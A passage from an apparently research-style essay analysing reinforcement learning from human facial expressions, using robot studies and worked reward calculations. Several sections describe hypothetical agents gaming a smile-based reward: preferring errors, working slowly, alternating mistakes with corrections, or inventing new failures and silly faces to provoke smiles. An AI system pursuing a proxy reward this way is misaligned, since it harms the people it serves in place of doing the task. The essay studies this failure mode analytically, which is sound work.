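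The students' median enjoyment rating for the polite arm was 4.5 out of 5 when it worked and 2.0 when it erred, and their median trust rating fell from 5.0 to 1.25. The wheeled robot's errors lowered ratings less. Median enjoyment of its polite version fell from 4.5 to 4.0, and its strict version scored 3.5 whether or not it erred. Kumar and colleagues note that their results contradict those of Mirnig and colleagues, and that each student compared all four versions, while each of NAO's participants met only one. Someone who has just used a working robot can more easily notice the effects of a faulty one's errors.

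Kumar and colleagues also suggest that the arm's errors hurt the ratings most because the students sat close to it and could see every mistake, whereas they watched the wheeled robot through its camera. This fits the results better than their other suggestion, that people forgive errors they can easily put right, because the students could easily correct the arm's misplaced cubes.

*An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, a Drexel University article, describes an experiment with errors closer to NAO's. Fifty men talked with a Pepper robot that either gestured and made eye contact or stayed still. After two error-free interactions, the robot began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and give illogical reasons for its advice. The men's trust fell sharply with both versions, and the robot's influence over their decisions fell by more than half. The errors always came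 last in a session of about two and a half hours, so tiredness may have contributed. The researchers measured trust rather than liking, and a person can distrust a robot's advice and still find the robot charming.

Repetition probably matters too. In Stiber and colleagues' hallway, 13 interactions contained more than one error, and in seven of them people made more negative remarks as the errors continued. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), children's frustration with a robot that repeatedly failed to understand them peaked by the third error. NAO's eight mistakes varied and were spread over twelve minutes, so they were less likely to become tedious.

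The studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but people seem most tolerant of mistakes that affect them little. NAO's errors had almost no effect on the tasks, and Mirnig and colleagues describe them as unrelated to the task. The Berlin robots' errors stopped people from getting the balls into the baskets, which was the goal of the task.

### Liking a robot and approving of its action

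The Berlin and Salzburg experiments measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Most of the Berlin ratings that fell were about how well the robots did their job, including how easy and productive they were to use, while the Salzburg ratings that rose were about how much people liked NAO. Weidemann and Rußwinkel also gave their participants an adapted version of the questionnaire that Mirnig and colleagues used, but the group differences they published come from the usability questions. Without likability ratings, we cannot tell whether the smiling, frustrated participants in Berlin liked the robots.

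Psychologists draw a similar distinction between warmth and competence. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) summarises research in which people judge others' competence mainly by how well they perform, and their warmth mainly by whether they seem to mean well. A clumsy friend can therefore seem warm without seeming competent. The distinction may also apply to robots. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) cites an experiment in which a more capable robot gained more trust based on its abilities, but no more trust based on an emotional bond.

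Liking is an attitude to the robot as a whole and can last through many good and bad actions, while approval concerns a particular action in a particular situation. The owner of the broken cup approves of an action if she would want the robot to do it again in the same circumstances. She may like the robot and laugh at its clumsiness but not want it to drop another cup.

A household robot's reward should capture its user's approval of its actions, because the robot uses the reward to choose what to do next. Knowing that the user likes the robot does not help it choose between gripping a cup and letting go.

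A person's liking for the robot would not harm a TAMER agent's learning if it added the same amount to every signal. Suppose the signal after action a is h(a) = L + q(a), where L is how much she likes the robot and q(a) is how much she approves of the action. Gripping the cup (q = 0.5) then ranks above dropping it (q = −0.5) whatever the value of L. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal, so it still learns to grip. However, it must treat a moment without a smile as a low signal, rather than skipping it as TAMER does.

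An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up its rewards over time, so even a constant L can cause problems. Suppose L is 0.2 at every step until the task ends, and γ, which discounts later rewards, is 0.9. Liking alone then adds about 1.3 to the total if the task takes ten steps and about 1.8 if it takes twenty. If the task itself earns the same reward either way, the robot earns more by working slowly and staying in her company.

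The Salzburg result suggests a worse problem, because the mistakes may have made people like the robot more. In an invented example where each endearing mistake adds 1.2 to the smile that follows it, dropping the cup scores L + 0.7 and gripping it scores L + 0.5, so the robot would learn to drop cups even though its owner disapproves every time. Mirnig and colleagues measured liking only once, after all the mistakes, so their experiment can't show whether it rose after each one.

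Some robots are meant to entertain. If a toy stutters "wow" and makes three teenagers laugh, it has arguably done its job, and its designer might want to reward it for the laughter. But that would make sense only if the teenagers wanted to hear the stutter again, and they might not find it funny the tenth time.

Neither experiment asked people to judge the robot's actions one at a time. An experimenter could film a person's face after every action, including successes, and then ask whether the robot should do the same thing next time. At the end of the session, she could ask how much the person likes the robot. The answers about single actions would show how often a smile goes with approval, and the final answers would show whether people who like the robot more smile more at everything it does.

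## Teaching a robot to dance: smile rates and the reward they imply

Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) came close to running that experiment in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration*. They filmed people while a robot got things both right and wrong, and after each attempt the robot asked whether it had done the task correctly. The study is tiny, but they report how often people smiled in both cases, which is enough to calculate the reward a robot would have inferred from the smiles.

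### A humanoid learns the Hokey Pokey

The robot was a DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid that stood on a raised platform facing its teacher. Seven women and four men taught it the Hokey Pokey, a common children's dance in North America. For each arm and leg in turn, the teacher put the limb in, took it out, put it in again and shook it, then raised both arms and waved them from side to side. A Kinect, a camera that measures depth, tracked the teacher's body, and the robot copied the movements that the Kinect program recognised. The researchers told participants that the study was about how well people can teach a robot, and none of the 11 worked out that it was really about their reactions to the robot's mistakes.

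When the teacher waved both arms, the robot performed everything it had learned and then asked whether it had danced correctly. If the teacher answered "affirmative", the lesson moved on to a new limb, and if the answer was "negative", the teacher went back to an old one. A lesson without mistakes would therefore contain four performances, of one, two, three and four limbs, or ten limb sequences in all.

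Hayes and colleagues programmed one mistake into each lesson. The robot either added three movements to a limb's sequence or made a single movement and skipped to the waving. It also made unplanned mistakes because some teachers ran two moves together and because putting a limb in looks much like shaking it. The researchers ended the lesson if a teacher was still answering "negative" after about 20 minutes.

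Two coders watched the recordings and counted the teachers' movements while the robot danced. They counted a smile whenever the lip corners went up (AU12), without judging the emotion behind it. They couldn't tell exactly when a teacher had noticed a mistake, so they worked limb by limb. If the teacher identified a mistake in the left leg's sequence, everything the teacher did during that sequence counted as a reaction to incorrect dancing. The researchers then divided the totals by the number of sequences of each kind.

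Here the teacher, rather than a coder as in the Salzburg videos, decided what was an error, which is closer to the definition of an undesired action. But the teachers' verdicts were not always reliable. Some teachers ignored mistakes to get on with the lesson, and one frowned, sighed, looked away and then said "affirmative". Mistakes like these would have been counted as correct, making correct and incorrect sequences look more alike than they were.

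### Smiles and nods at the wrong steps

These are the average numbers of each behaviour per sequence:

| Behaviour | Correct sequence | Incorrect sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Head nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Lowered eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Glance away from the robot | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The teachers smiled about 7 times per hundred correct sequences and 15 times per hundred incorrect ones. They also nodded almost twice as often when the robot was wrong. Yet Hayes and colleagues write in their discussion that nods and smiles seem common when the robot dances correctly, and frowns and head shakes when it does not, and they conclude that smiling and nodding were responses to correct behaviour. Their table shows this pattern for frowns and head shakes but the opposite for smiles and nods.

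The way the coders divided the performances may be part of the explanation. If a teacher nodded along to the first two movements of a sequence, then shook her head when the third went wrong, the nods would count as reactions to a mistake. Sequences with three extra movements also lasted longer, which gave people more time to smile. Neither effect would explain why the researchers had the opposite impression. A likelier reason is that most of the dancing was correct, so most of the smiles they saw came during it, even though an incorrect sequence was more likely to draw one. They do not report how many sequences of each kind there were, but the calculation further on shows how common mistakes would have to be for this explanation to fail.

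The smile rates depend on very few smiles. The coders found 351 behaviours, about 32 per participant. Going by the published rates, at most about 7% of these were smiles, or about 25 in the whole study. One expressive teacher accounted for more than a fifth of all the behaviours, while three teachers showed hardly any, even when they had noticed a mistake. If a fifth of the sequences were wrong, there were roughly 13 smiles during correct sequences and seven during incorrect ones. With so few smiles, the likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just under one to about five, and it would be even less certain if a few people did most of the smiling. Hayes and colleagues ran no significance tests because they thought 11 participants were too few.

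The calculations below use the published rates without adjustment, to show how a reward behaves when people smile in this pattern. They treat each rate as a probability, so 0.15 means a 15% chance of a smile during an incorrect sequence. This is accurate only if people rarely smiled twice in one sequence. If smiles at mistakes had always come in pairs, only 7.5% of the incorrect sequences would have contained a smile, almost the same as for the correct ones.

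### Counting a smile as +1

Suppose the robot scores +1 for a sequence with a smile and 0 for one without. Its average reward for a correct sequence is then P(smile | desired), the probability of a smile given that the action was desired. Its average reward for a mistake is P(smile | undesired). The difference between the two is the reward gap:

reward gap = P(smile | desired) − P(smile | undesired) = 0.07 − 0.15 = −0.08

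The gap is negative, so mistakes bring more reward on average than good dancing, and an agent that learns these averages correctly will come to prefer mistakes.

The same formula covers movements that only sometimes go wrong. If a routine fails with probability q, its average reward is 0.07 + 0.08q. A routine that always works averages 0.07, one that fails half the time averages 0.11, and one that always fails averages 0.15. The robot would therefore rank less reliable routines higher and choose the least reliable one.

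The robot would learn this slowly. To tell a 15% chance of a smile from a 7% chance with reasonable confidence, an agent would need to try each option about 120 times. With fewer tries, its choice would depend more on luck than on the difference in smile rates. Ten or 20 sequences per lesson would be too few to teach the robot anything, including how to dance badly.

Frowns give the robot a better signal. If each frown counts −1, the average reward is 0.07 − 0.21 = −0.14 for a correct sequence and 0.15 − 0.53 = −0.38 for an incorrect one. If nods also count +1 and head shakes −1, the averages become −0.08 and −0.46. A correct sequence then gets 0.38 more reward than an incorrect one, so the agent ranks them in the right order.

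All of that improvement comes from the negative signals. Frowns add 0.32 to the reward gap and head shakes add 0.20, while smiles subtract 0.08 and nods subtract 0.06. A robot that ignored smiles and nods would do better, with a gap of 0.52. Arakawa and colleagues gave their robot car a hand-written mapping with the same structure as smiles minus frowns. That mapping would rank these dances correctly if its classifier recognised frowns as readily as the coders did.

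The ranking also depends on the value of a smile, w. With only smiles and frowns in the mapping, and a frown counting −1, the gap is 0.32 − 0.08w, which is negative when w is more than four. An engineer who set w to five to encourage the robot would again reward mistakes.

Another drawback of the combined reward is that even correct dancing earns less than zero. People frowned during a fifth of the correct sequences. They may have been concentrating, and the coders' definition of a frown included pressed lips, which also accompany embarrassed and affiliative smiles. An agent that only chooses between two ways of dancing is unaffected, since −0.08 is still higher than −0.46. But if the robot can also stand still, and nobody reacts when it does, doing nothing earns zero and is the best choice. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which adds up its rewards, would also earn more by finishing early,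 whereas in the earlier problem people's liking for the robot rewarded it for taking longer.

### How many smiles follow a mistake

The likelihood ratio of a smile in this study is 0.15 / 0.07, or about 2.1, so a smile roughly doubles the odds that the robot has made a mistake. The ratio for a frown is 0.53 / 0.21, or about 2.5, so a smile was nearly as good a sign of a mistake as a frown. Head shakes have a much higher ratio, 21, but the coders can have seen only two or three of them during correct sequences, so the true ratio could easily be half or double that.

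The probability that a smile comes during a mistake also depends on how often the robot makes mistakes. If 20% of its sequences are wrong, 1,000 sequences include 200 incorrect ones, with 200 × 0.15 = 30 smiles, and 800 correct ones, with 800 × 0.07 = 56 smiles. Only 30 of the 86 smiles, or 35%, come during mistakes. Correct and incorrect sequences get equal numbers of smiles when the share of incorrect sequences, p, satisfies 0.15p = 0.07(1 − p), so p = 0.07 / 0.22, or about 32%.

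| Share of sequences that are wrong | Share of smiles that come during wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% |

The researchers' text can be consistent with their table. They noticed that people who smiled and nodded along typically answered "affirmative" afterwards. Even with smiles twice as likely during a mistake, the researchers should have seen this pattern if fewer than about a third of the sequences were wrong.

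Being right 80% of the time does not make it safe for a robot to learn from smiles, even though about two thirds of them follow something it did well. An agent like TAMER compares the average reward per attempt for each action, so the base rate does not affect the comparison. The robot in the example gets 56 smiles from 800 correct attempts, but its 200 mistakes are more than twice as rewarding per attempt. A designer can use the base rate to judge what a given smile probably followed, but needs the reward gap to predict which way the robot's behaviour will move.

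The base rate does matter to an agent that is just starting to learn. Suppose the agent begins by predicting zero for every action, always takes the action with the highest prediction, and breaks ties at random. Its predictions stay at zero, and it keeps choosing at random, until the first smile raises the prediction for one action. Later attempts without a smile can lower that prediction but never bring it back to zero, so the agent never tries anything else.

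The robot's final behavior depends entirely on which action happens to draw the first smile. With one right way to move a limb and one wrong way, the chance that the first smile follows the wrong one is 0.15 / 0.22, or 68%. With three wrong ways and one right way, the chance is 0.45 / 0.52, or 87%. Knox and Stone could rely on trainers to punish a bad action, but a mapping that scores only smiles has no punishments.

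### When people smile equally often at both

If people smile as often after successes as after mistakes, every action gets the same reward on average, so more data does not help the robot tell successes from mistakes.

However, a robot in this position can look as though it has learned something. The agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction will still settle on whichever action drew the first smile. If one action is right and three are wrong, it will settle on a wrong one 75% of the time and keep repeating it. An agent with some built-in random exploration would instead drift from one action to another.

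The coffee robot in the university hallway may have been a similar case. People smiled about as often in response to its errors as at other times. They laughed in response to 35% of the errors and, outside the errors, in 33% of the interactions. Stiber and colleagues recorded grimaces in response to 21% of the errors and never outside them. These figures are only a rough guide because the periods compared were very unequal. But in both this study and the dance study, negative expressions separated the robot's mistakes from its successes, and smiles did not show approval.

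A designer who knows how a reward signal goes wrong can sometimes correct it. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) presents a method for rewards observed with errors at known rates. The method replaces each observed reward with a surrogate value, chosen so that the surrogates average out to the true reward.

The same idea works for the dance. Suppose the true reward is +1 for a correct sequence and −1 for an incorrect one, and let x be the surrogate for a smile and y the surrogate for no smile. They have to satisfy two equations:

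- 0.07x + 0.93y = 1 (correct sequences)
- 0.15x + 0.85y = −1 (incorrect sequences)

The solution is x = −22.25 points for each smile and y = 2.75 points for each sequence without one. The averages are now in the right order. The agent still needs about 120 attempts at each option to detect the difference, because the surrogates change the direction of the signal but don't reduce its noise.

The difference between x and y is 2 divided by the reward gap. As the gap shrinks, the surrogates grow, and one unlucky smile can cancel the credit for dozens of correct sequences. When the gap is zero, the equations have no solution. A program can learn a similar reaction mapping from data without anyone working out the equations, but the same limit applies if it receives only smiles.

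### When the joke wears off

Hayes and colleagues suspected that the chance of a smile after a mistake changes, though this section has so far treated it as constant. They suggest that a person may smile in amusement at a robot's first mistake but give negative feedback once the mistakes continue, and they write that this appeared to happen with some of their participants. They do not say how many, and their table combines early and late mistakes. The shift from smiles to negative feedback would make sense if surprise was part of what amused people, since eight of the 11 participants thought the robot understood the dance fairly well until its first mistake.

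Some teachers also stopped paying attention after a mistake. One looked away from the robot throughout a limb's sequence, and two busied their hands with something else. When a robot detects fewer smiles late in a lesson, the cause may be boredom as much as displeasure.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, 42 people directed a "robot", played by an actor, to put clothes into baskets. The actor deliberately made six errors with most participants, whose reactions usually weakened from the first error to the last. One participant laughed, leaned forward and smiled at the first error but only smiled and said "ok" at the fourth. Another participant's laughter did not weaken. They laughed straight after both the fourth and fifth errors, each time saying "no" and politely asking the robot to try again.

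In *Calling for Backup*, children's amusement also stayed about the same, at a low level, while their frustration rose over the robot's three failures to understand them. A reward based only on smiles would have barely changed as the children grew more frustrated. However, the three failures took only about 36 seconds on average, which may be too short for amusement to fade.

Smiling can even increase while a robot's performance stays the same. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people met a NAO robot several times. The robot's error rate stayed constant, but people trusted it more over the sessions, and the researchers took their smiling as one sign of this. A robot that learned from those smiles would have received more reward over time without making fewer errors.

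People's reactions to welcome behaviour can also fade. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) recorded 72 people playing Space Invaders with a NAO robot as a teammate. In some games the robot's spaceship crossed to the player's side to help. Players' faces moved more during these visits in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth, as measured by the sum of all their facial action units. In the last two games the robot visited only at the end, after finishing its own side, so timing may explain part of the drop. In a second experiment, 40 people sat for a robot photographer that told jokes and changed its pose, and their expressions faded slightly over 24 robot actions.

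If smiles at successes and smiles at mistakes become less frequent by the same proportion, the likelihood ratio does not change. Halving both rates in the dance study would give 0.035 for successes and 0.075 for mistakes, and a smile would still double the odds of a mistake. But the reward gap would also halve, to −0.04, so an agent would need about twice as many attempts to detect it.

The harder case for a learning agent is the one Hayes and colleagues describe, in which only the amusement at mistakes fades. In an invented example, a person smiles at the first mistake with probability 0.40, and the probability halves each time the robot repeats it, to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The chance of a smile at a correct action stays at 0.07. From the fourth mistake onwards, the expected reward is higher for a correct action than for the mistake. But if the agent averages all the signals it has received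 for the mistake, the early smiles keep the expected average above 0.07 until the twelfth mistake.

An agent can forget faster by giving recent signals more weight. If it moved its prediction 30% of the way towards each new signal, its expected value for the mistake would drop below 0.07 after the sixth signal. But a single chance smile would then raise the prediction for any action by almost a third of a point. If the engineer lets the robot learn only during its first few days and then freezes its behaviour, neither kind of averaging will help, because people are still amused by the mistake while the robot is learning.

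The robot recovers much faster if frowns replace the smiles. If it scores +1 for a smile at its first mistake and −1 for a frown at each later one, its average is zero after two mistakes and negative after three. The owner of the dropped cup would lose perhaps two more cups than if she had frowned the first time. That loss is small for a single kind of mistake, but a robot that is still exploring makes many kinds, and she may find each new one funny.

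Some indirect evidence suggests that a new kind of failure gets a fresh reaction. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. Some participants saw the same failure each time, while others saw the robot freeze for 15 seconds in one puzzle, put a piece in the wrong place in another and fail to grip a piece in a third. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the same failure recurred, which suggests that people get used to a familiar failure more than to failures in general. The researchers measured opinions rather than smiles, so it is a guess that amusement follows the same pattern. If it does, a smile works as a novelty bonus, and an exploring robot can keep earning it by finding new ways to fail.

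Approval can also depend on the robot's earlier mistakes. In the dance study, one teacher nodded after each movement of a limb that the robot had previously got wrong, and stopped nodding when it made another mistake. Stiber and colleagues found that three of their seven returning customers reacted when the coffee robot succeeded at a step it had failed before, in one case with a smile and a thumbs up. The approval was real, but the robot would not have received it without the earlier failure. An agent that adds up its rewards could therefore get a higher total by alternating mistakes and corrections than by being right every time, as long as its owner kept congratulating it.

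Changing reactions also make it harder to train programs to interpret faces. Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025), in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, used recordings of 26 people whose robot failed three times in a row, and trained separate programs on each person. A program trained on reactions at every stage detected failures from the face with 93.5% accuracy. One trained only on reactions to the first failure was 74% accurate on the second and third. The 93.5% is probably too high, because the researchers shuffled the video frames before splitting them into training and test sets, so some test frames were almost identical to training frames. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from this shuffling rather than from a change in people's faces.

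The surrogate reward for the dance has the same weakness, because it assumes that smile rates stay as the designer measured them. Suppose people tire of the robot's mistakes and their chance of smiling at one falls from 0.15 to 0.05. With a smile still worth −22.25 and no smile worth 2.75, a mistake now earns 0.05 × (−22.25) + 0.95 × 2.75 = 1.5 on average, while a correct sequence earns 1. The correction was meant to stop rewarding the robot for amusing mistakes, but it now rewards mistakes more than correct sequences.

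## Agents trained to treat a smile as approval

Nobody trained a robot on the smiles from the dance study, but between 2016 and 2020 five research groups built systems that learned from people's faces. They assigned value to a smile in different ways, and the method determines whether laughter at a mistake would mislead the system.

Cui and colleagues, who tested their own reaction mapping on a taxi game, wrote in an appendix that four of the five agents were built on the assumption that a smile always counts as positive feedback. Their criticism fits only two of the four, because the other two learned what a face meant from buttons people pressed. It fits the fifth agent, a sketch-drawing program they left out, better than it fits those two.

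### Smiles that counted as good from the start

The robot car that Arakawa and colleagues built fits the criticism exactly, since its hand-written mapping scored every "happy" face as +1. The car had to find its way through a physical maze while a camera watched its user. It kept two sets of estimates. One, Q, predicted the long-term reward from the maze itself, and the other, H, predicted the user's reaction, as a TAMER agent does. The car took the action with the highest value of

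α_q Q + α_h H

where the two weights both started at one. The researchers multiplied α_h by 0.9999 at every step, so the user's influence halved after about 7,000 steps and eventually disappeared.

They tested the method mainly in simulated mazes and taxi errands. A program stood in for the person, giving +1 for each move towards the goal and −1 for other moves, sometimes a step or two late. The agent that learned from both sources beat agents that learned from only one. The researchers describe the real car more briefly and give no learning curve, but they report that it learned the maze even though the software misread about 15% of the user's expressions, reversing the sign of the feedback.

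Random misreadings like these do limited damage. If 15% of the signals flip, a right move averages 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 and a wrong one averages −0.70, so right moves still rank above wrong ones. A user who laughs every time the car bumps into a wall causes a worse error, because it always affects the same action. Bumping into the wall would then average 0.70 too, and H would rate it the same as a right move. The maze's own reward would eventually correct the car, but a robot in a kitchen has no such reward.

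*Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, 2019) also fixed the value of a smile in advance, but the smiles came from people driving a simulated car, not from people reacting to a machine's performance. Five people each drove around a large maze for about 11 minutes, with instructions only to explore. Software scored their smiles from a webcam, and a neural network learned to predict from the view ahead how likely the driver was to be smiling.

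The researchers then added this prediction to a program that had learned to steer by copying a human driver. From five steering angles, the program chose the angle a with the highest value of

f(x, a) + 6h(x, a)

Here f is the copied driver's preference for angle a given the view x, and h is the predicted smile for the view in that direction. The researchers chose the weight of six by cross-validation, which compares settings on data held back from training.

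With the smile term, the car drove for 80 seconds on average before it crashed, compared with 53 seconds without it. It covered 1,059 square metres per drive instead of 727, and it crashed 27 times in the test instead of 38. With another reward, modelled on the body's stress responses, the car drove for longer than with the smile term (88 seconds) but covered less ground (953 square metres). Each average comes from a few dozen drives, and the researchers give no margins of error.

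Zadok and colleagues say that they used smiles as a sign of enjoyment and did not try to model why people smile. A driver who grinned whenever he nearly hit a wall would have taught the network to expect smiles near walls. The drop in crashes suggests that this was not the main pattern. It doesn't show that the network had learned to predict enjoyment, since a network that preferred open views would also have crashed less.

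### A drawing program and its viewers

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, checked what a smile meant before using it. They started with Sketch RNN, a neural network that turns a list of 128 numbers into a line drawing of a familiar thing such as a cat or a crab. In a pilot study, seven people rated 30 sketches while a webcam program measured their expressions. Ratings were higher when people looked amused (r = 0.55) or content (0.58), and lower when they looked sad (−0.41) or showed a frown of concentration (−0.58).

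With only 30 sketches in the sample, the true correlation for amusement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Still, the researchers relied on this sample and from then on always counted more amusement as better, whatever had caused it. Cui and colleagues didn't list this system, but it treats smiles as positive feedback more consistently than the two that learned from buttons.

Next, 28 people looked at 334 sketches. One network learned to predict viewers' expressions from the 128 numbers that encoded each drawing. A second learned to alter those numbers to make the predicted expressions more positive. The researchers describe the new cats as having larger, smiling faces with whiskers, and the new rhinoceroses as looking more like rhinoceroses.

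Jaques and colleagues knew that smiles could mislead. They cite Hoque and Picard's work on students who smiled when frustrated, and they noticed people smiling at the idea of a machine that draws or at their own faces in the webcam feed. One user smiled broadly at a drawing no better than a scribble. People's expressions also grew sadder as they saw more sketches.

The program scored each expression relative to that person's average, which would cancel out constant amusement at the whole idea. Smiles at the webcam should be equally common for good and bad drawings, so they slow learning without reversing it. A reaction tied to bad drawings, such as laughter at a cat with five legs, could reverse it.

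In this case, learning from faces did improve the drawings. In a double-blind test, viewers looked more amused and less sad at the new sketches than at the old ones. More importantly, 79 people who chose between pairs of sketches preferred the new one 2,843 times and the old one 1,770 times, or 62% in favor of the new. Because they stated a preference, this result doesn't depend on interpreting a smile.

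### Letting a button say what a face means

Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, did not assign any facial expression a value in advance. Their agent controlled a simulated gripper and had to choose the grip its user wanted for each object, a problem that people with artificial arms face. The user had one button, which took five points from the agent and returned it to its starting position. Nothing else changed the agent's score.

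The agent used the user's face only as input. Every tenth of a second, it received the positions of 23 points around the eyebrows and mouth, but no information about the object or the grip it had chosen. It learned how much punishment tended to follow each action when the face looked a certain way.

The user looked neutral or sad while the grip was wrong and pleased when it was right. Whenever the agent moved forward while the user looked neutral, the user pressed the button to punish it, so the value of that action dropped below zero. Moving forward when the user looked pleased brought no punishment, so its value stayed higher. The agent learned to keep switching grips until the user looked pleased, and then to reach for the object. If the user had laughed at wrong grips and kept a straight face at right ones, the agent would have learned to wait for the straight face.

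In the hardest test, the agent met a new object in each of 15 rounds. Users pressed the button 137 times on average with the agent that watched the face, compared with 624 times with an agent that could not see it. Part of this gap arose because the second agent was given only a label for each object, so it could not apply what it learned about one object to the next. When there were only two grips to choose from, the agent that could not see the face did better.

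The experiment had one well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to show pleasure or displeasure with simple, repeatable expressions. The program had no built-in assumption that smiles were good, but the user had in effect agreed to use them that way. Spontaneous laughter at a clumsy grip was unlikely.

### Museum visitors teach Mario

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, also used buttons to interpret faces, on a far larger scale. Their experiment at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam involved 561 visitors aged 6 to 72. Li, Hung and Whiteson, in the first report on the experiment, counted 352 children and 209 adults. The visitors came in groups of up to four, typically families or friends. Each sat at a separate table, facing away from the others, with a camera on the screen.

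Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes teaching a TAMER agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. The character has to run to the right while avoiding pits and monsters, and it can pick up coins. One key gave the agent +1 and another gave it −1. The researchers later excluded 63 people, most of whom had not fully understood the instructions, pressed keys at random or interrupted their relatives, which left 498.

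Li and colleagues told 254 of the museum visitors that the agent would learn from their faces as well as their key presses, and asked them to look happy or sad to match each press. But only the key presses trained the agent, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in the museum. They also showed 289 visitors a leaderboard with the scores of everyone in their group. Combining the two variations gave four conditions.

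The researchers had noted in earlier work that trainers press keys often at first and much less later, and the same happened here. If a program could predict from a trainer's face which key she would have pressed, the agent could keep learning after she tired of pressing. To build such a program, they cut a clip from one second before each key press to one second after, which gave 107,395 clips of positive feedback and 99,702 of negative. They aligned each face to a standard frontal view, then trained a neural network to predict which key was pressed from the sequence of frames. They always tested the network on people whose clips were not in its training data.

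| Condition | Positive presses named correctly | Negative presses named correctly | All presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told to use their faces | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Leaderboard and told to use their faces | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Li and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing, which is right about half the time. In both conditions where visitors were told to use their faces, one key accounted for about 58% of the presses, so a program that always named that key would have been right about as often. The network still did better in every condition.

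The first row is closest to ordinary life, because nobody had asked those visitors to perform or compete. The network labelled 62% of their positive presses as positive, but also 31% of their negative ones. A "positive" label therefore doubled the odds that the visitor had pressed the positive key. The reward gap between the two kinds of press is 0.31, whereas counting smiles in the dance study gave a gap of −0.08. However, the network had a big advantage over counting smiles, because it used the whole face and its movement over time and had learned from tens of thousands of other people's judgements.

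Visitors who knew that their facial expressions counted as feedback moved their mouths more, which Li and colleagues attributed to exaggeration. The leaderboard increased movement over almost the whole face. Some of that movement may have been a reaction to beating or losing to a relative. If most of it had been, visitors' expressions should have become harder to match to the keys they pressed, but they became easier to match.

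### Learning from the predicted feedback

Li and colleagues then tested whether an agent could learn from the network's predictions. They replaced each key press in the recorded training sessions with the key the network predicted, then trained a new agent on the result. After every 200 steps, they saved the agent's behaviour and tested it on 20 games.

In three of the four conditions, the agent did only slightly better than one trained on random feedback. In the condition with the leaderboard and the instruction to use faces, its score reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for an agent trained on the true sign of every key press. Both scores are low, since finishing a level earns 100 points, and Li and colleagues call the learning modest.

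The network's error rate does not fully explain such weak results. Even in the keys-only condition, an action that a visitor approved of would average 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, and one she disapproved of would average 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.38. The approved action still averages higher, so with enough presses for each action the agent should have learned. One possible reason it didn't is that errors cluster by person. A network that is right 66% of the time overall may be accurate for some people and usually wrong for others, and an agent trained by someone in the second group would learn the wrong behavior however long the training lasted. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy for individual trainers.

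Another reason is that the agents trained on true signs also did poorly after a good start. The researchers saw that visitors first taught Mario to run right, then moved on to harder things like picking up mushrooms, which adds nothing to the score. An agent that learned from the original key presses, with the credit from each press spread over several actions, recovered from this change, but one that learned only from plus and minus signs did not.

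The simulation was also easier than real use because each key press marked when a face was feedback, so the network only had to classify which kind. A robot without a button would have to work out the timing too, and might mistake a smile at a passing joke for feedback. The simulation was also less realistic because the agent in the recorded sessions was learning from key presses, so the recordings contain no reactions to mistakes made by an agent learning from faces.

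### What faces did during negative feedback

Visitors who laughed while pressing the negative key would be a large-scale example of smiles that do not signal approval. Li and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They tracked 512 points on each face and measured how much the points moved around each key press, but they combined positive and negative presses. The amount of movement also may not distinguish a grin from a grimace, because both can move the points equally far.

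The network's error rate does not show how often people smiled at failure. In the keys-only condition, the network labelled the face as positive in 31% of negative presses, but some of those faces may have been blank. It may also have labelled some smiles correctly as negative. If visitors often grinned while punishing Mario for running into a pit, the network could have learned to associate that kind of grin with the negative key.

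Scoring AU12 in the clips recorded after both kinds of press would give the missing likelihood ratio of a smile. Nearly 100,000 negative presses would be enough to estimate it for many individual visitors as well. The comparison should use only visitors who had not been told to look happy or sad, since the others were following a rule that made smiles mean approval.

Cui and colleagues are therefore wrong that this network assumed a smile to be positive, though the instructions given to half of the visitors did treat it that way. Li and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe face valuing as mapping expressions to predefined numbers. The only predefined number in that experiment was the five points deducted for pressing the button.

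### Smiles produced by any means

An agent may misread smiles, and better data can reduce these errors. Even if it had read every past smile correctly, an agent rewarded for smiles could still look for new ways to cause them.

Suppose people smile after 80% of a robot's successes and 20% of its failures. A mapping that scores each smile as +1 correctly ranks successes above failures. Then the robot tries dropping a cup and pulling a silly face, and its owner smiles 95% of the time. This action gets the highest average reward, even though the mapping was accurate for everything the robot had done before. More recordings of successes and ordinary failures would not have revealed the problem.

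Jaques and colleagues argue that an agent motivated by people's expressed satisfaction will be less likely to act against their interests. That is reasonable when the agent can influence expressions only by doing its job better, which is largely true of a program that can only draw. But the program gave its cats bigger smiles, and viewers may have smiled back whether or not the drawing was good. The preference test is reassuring because it would have revealed whether the program was drawing worse cats with funnier faces.

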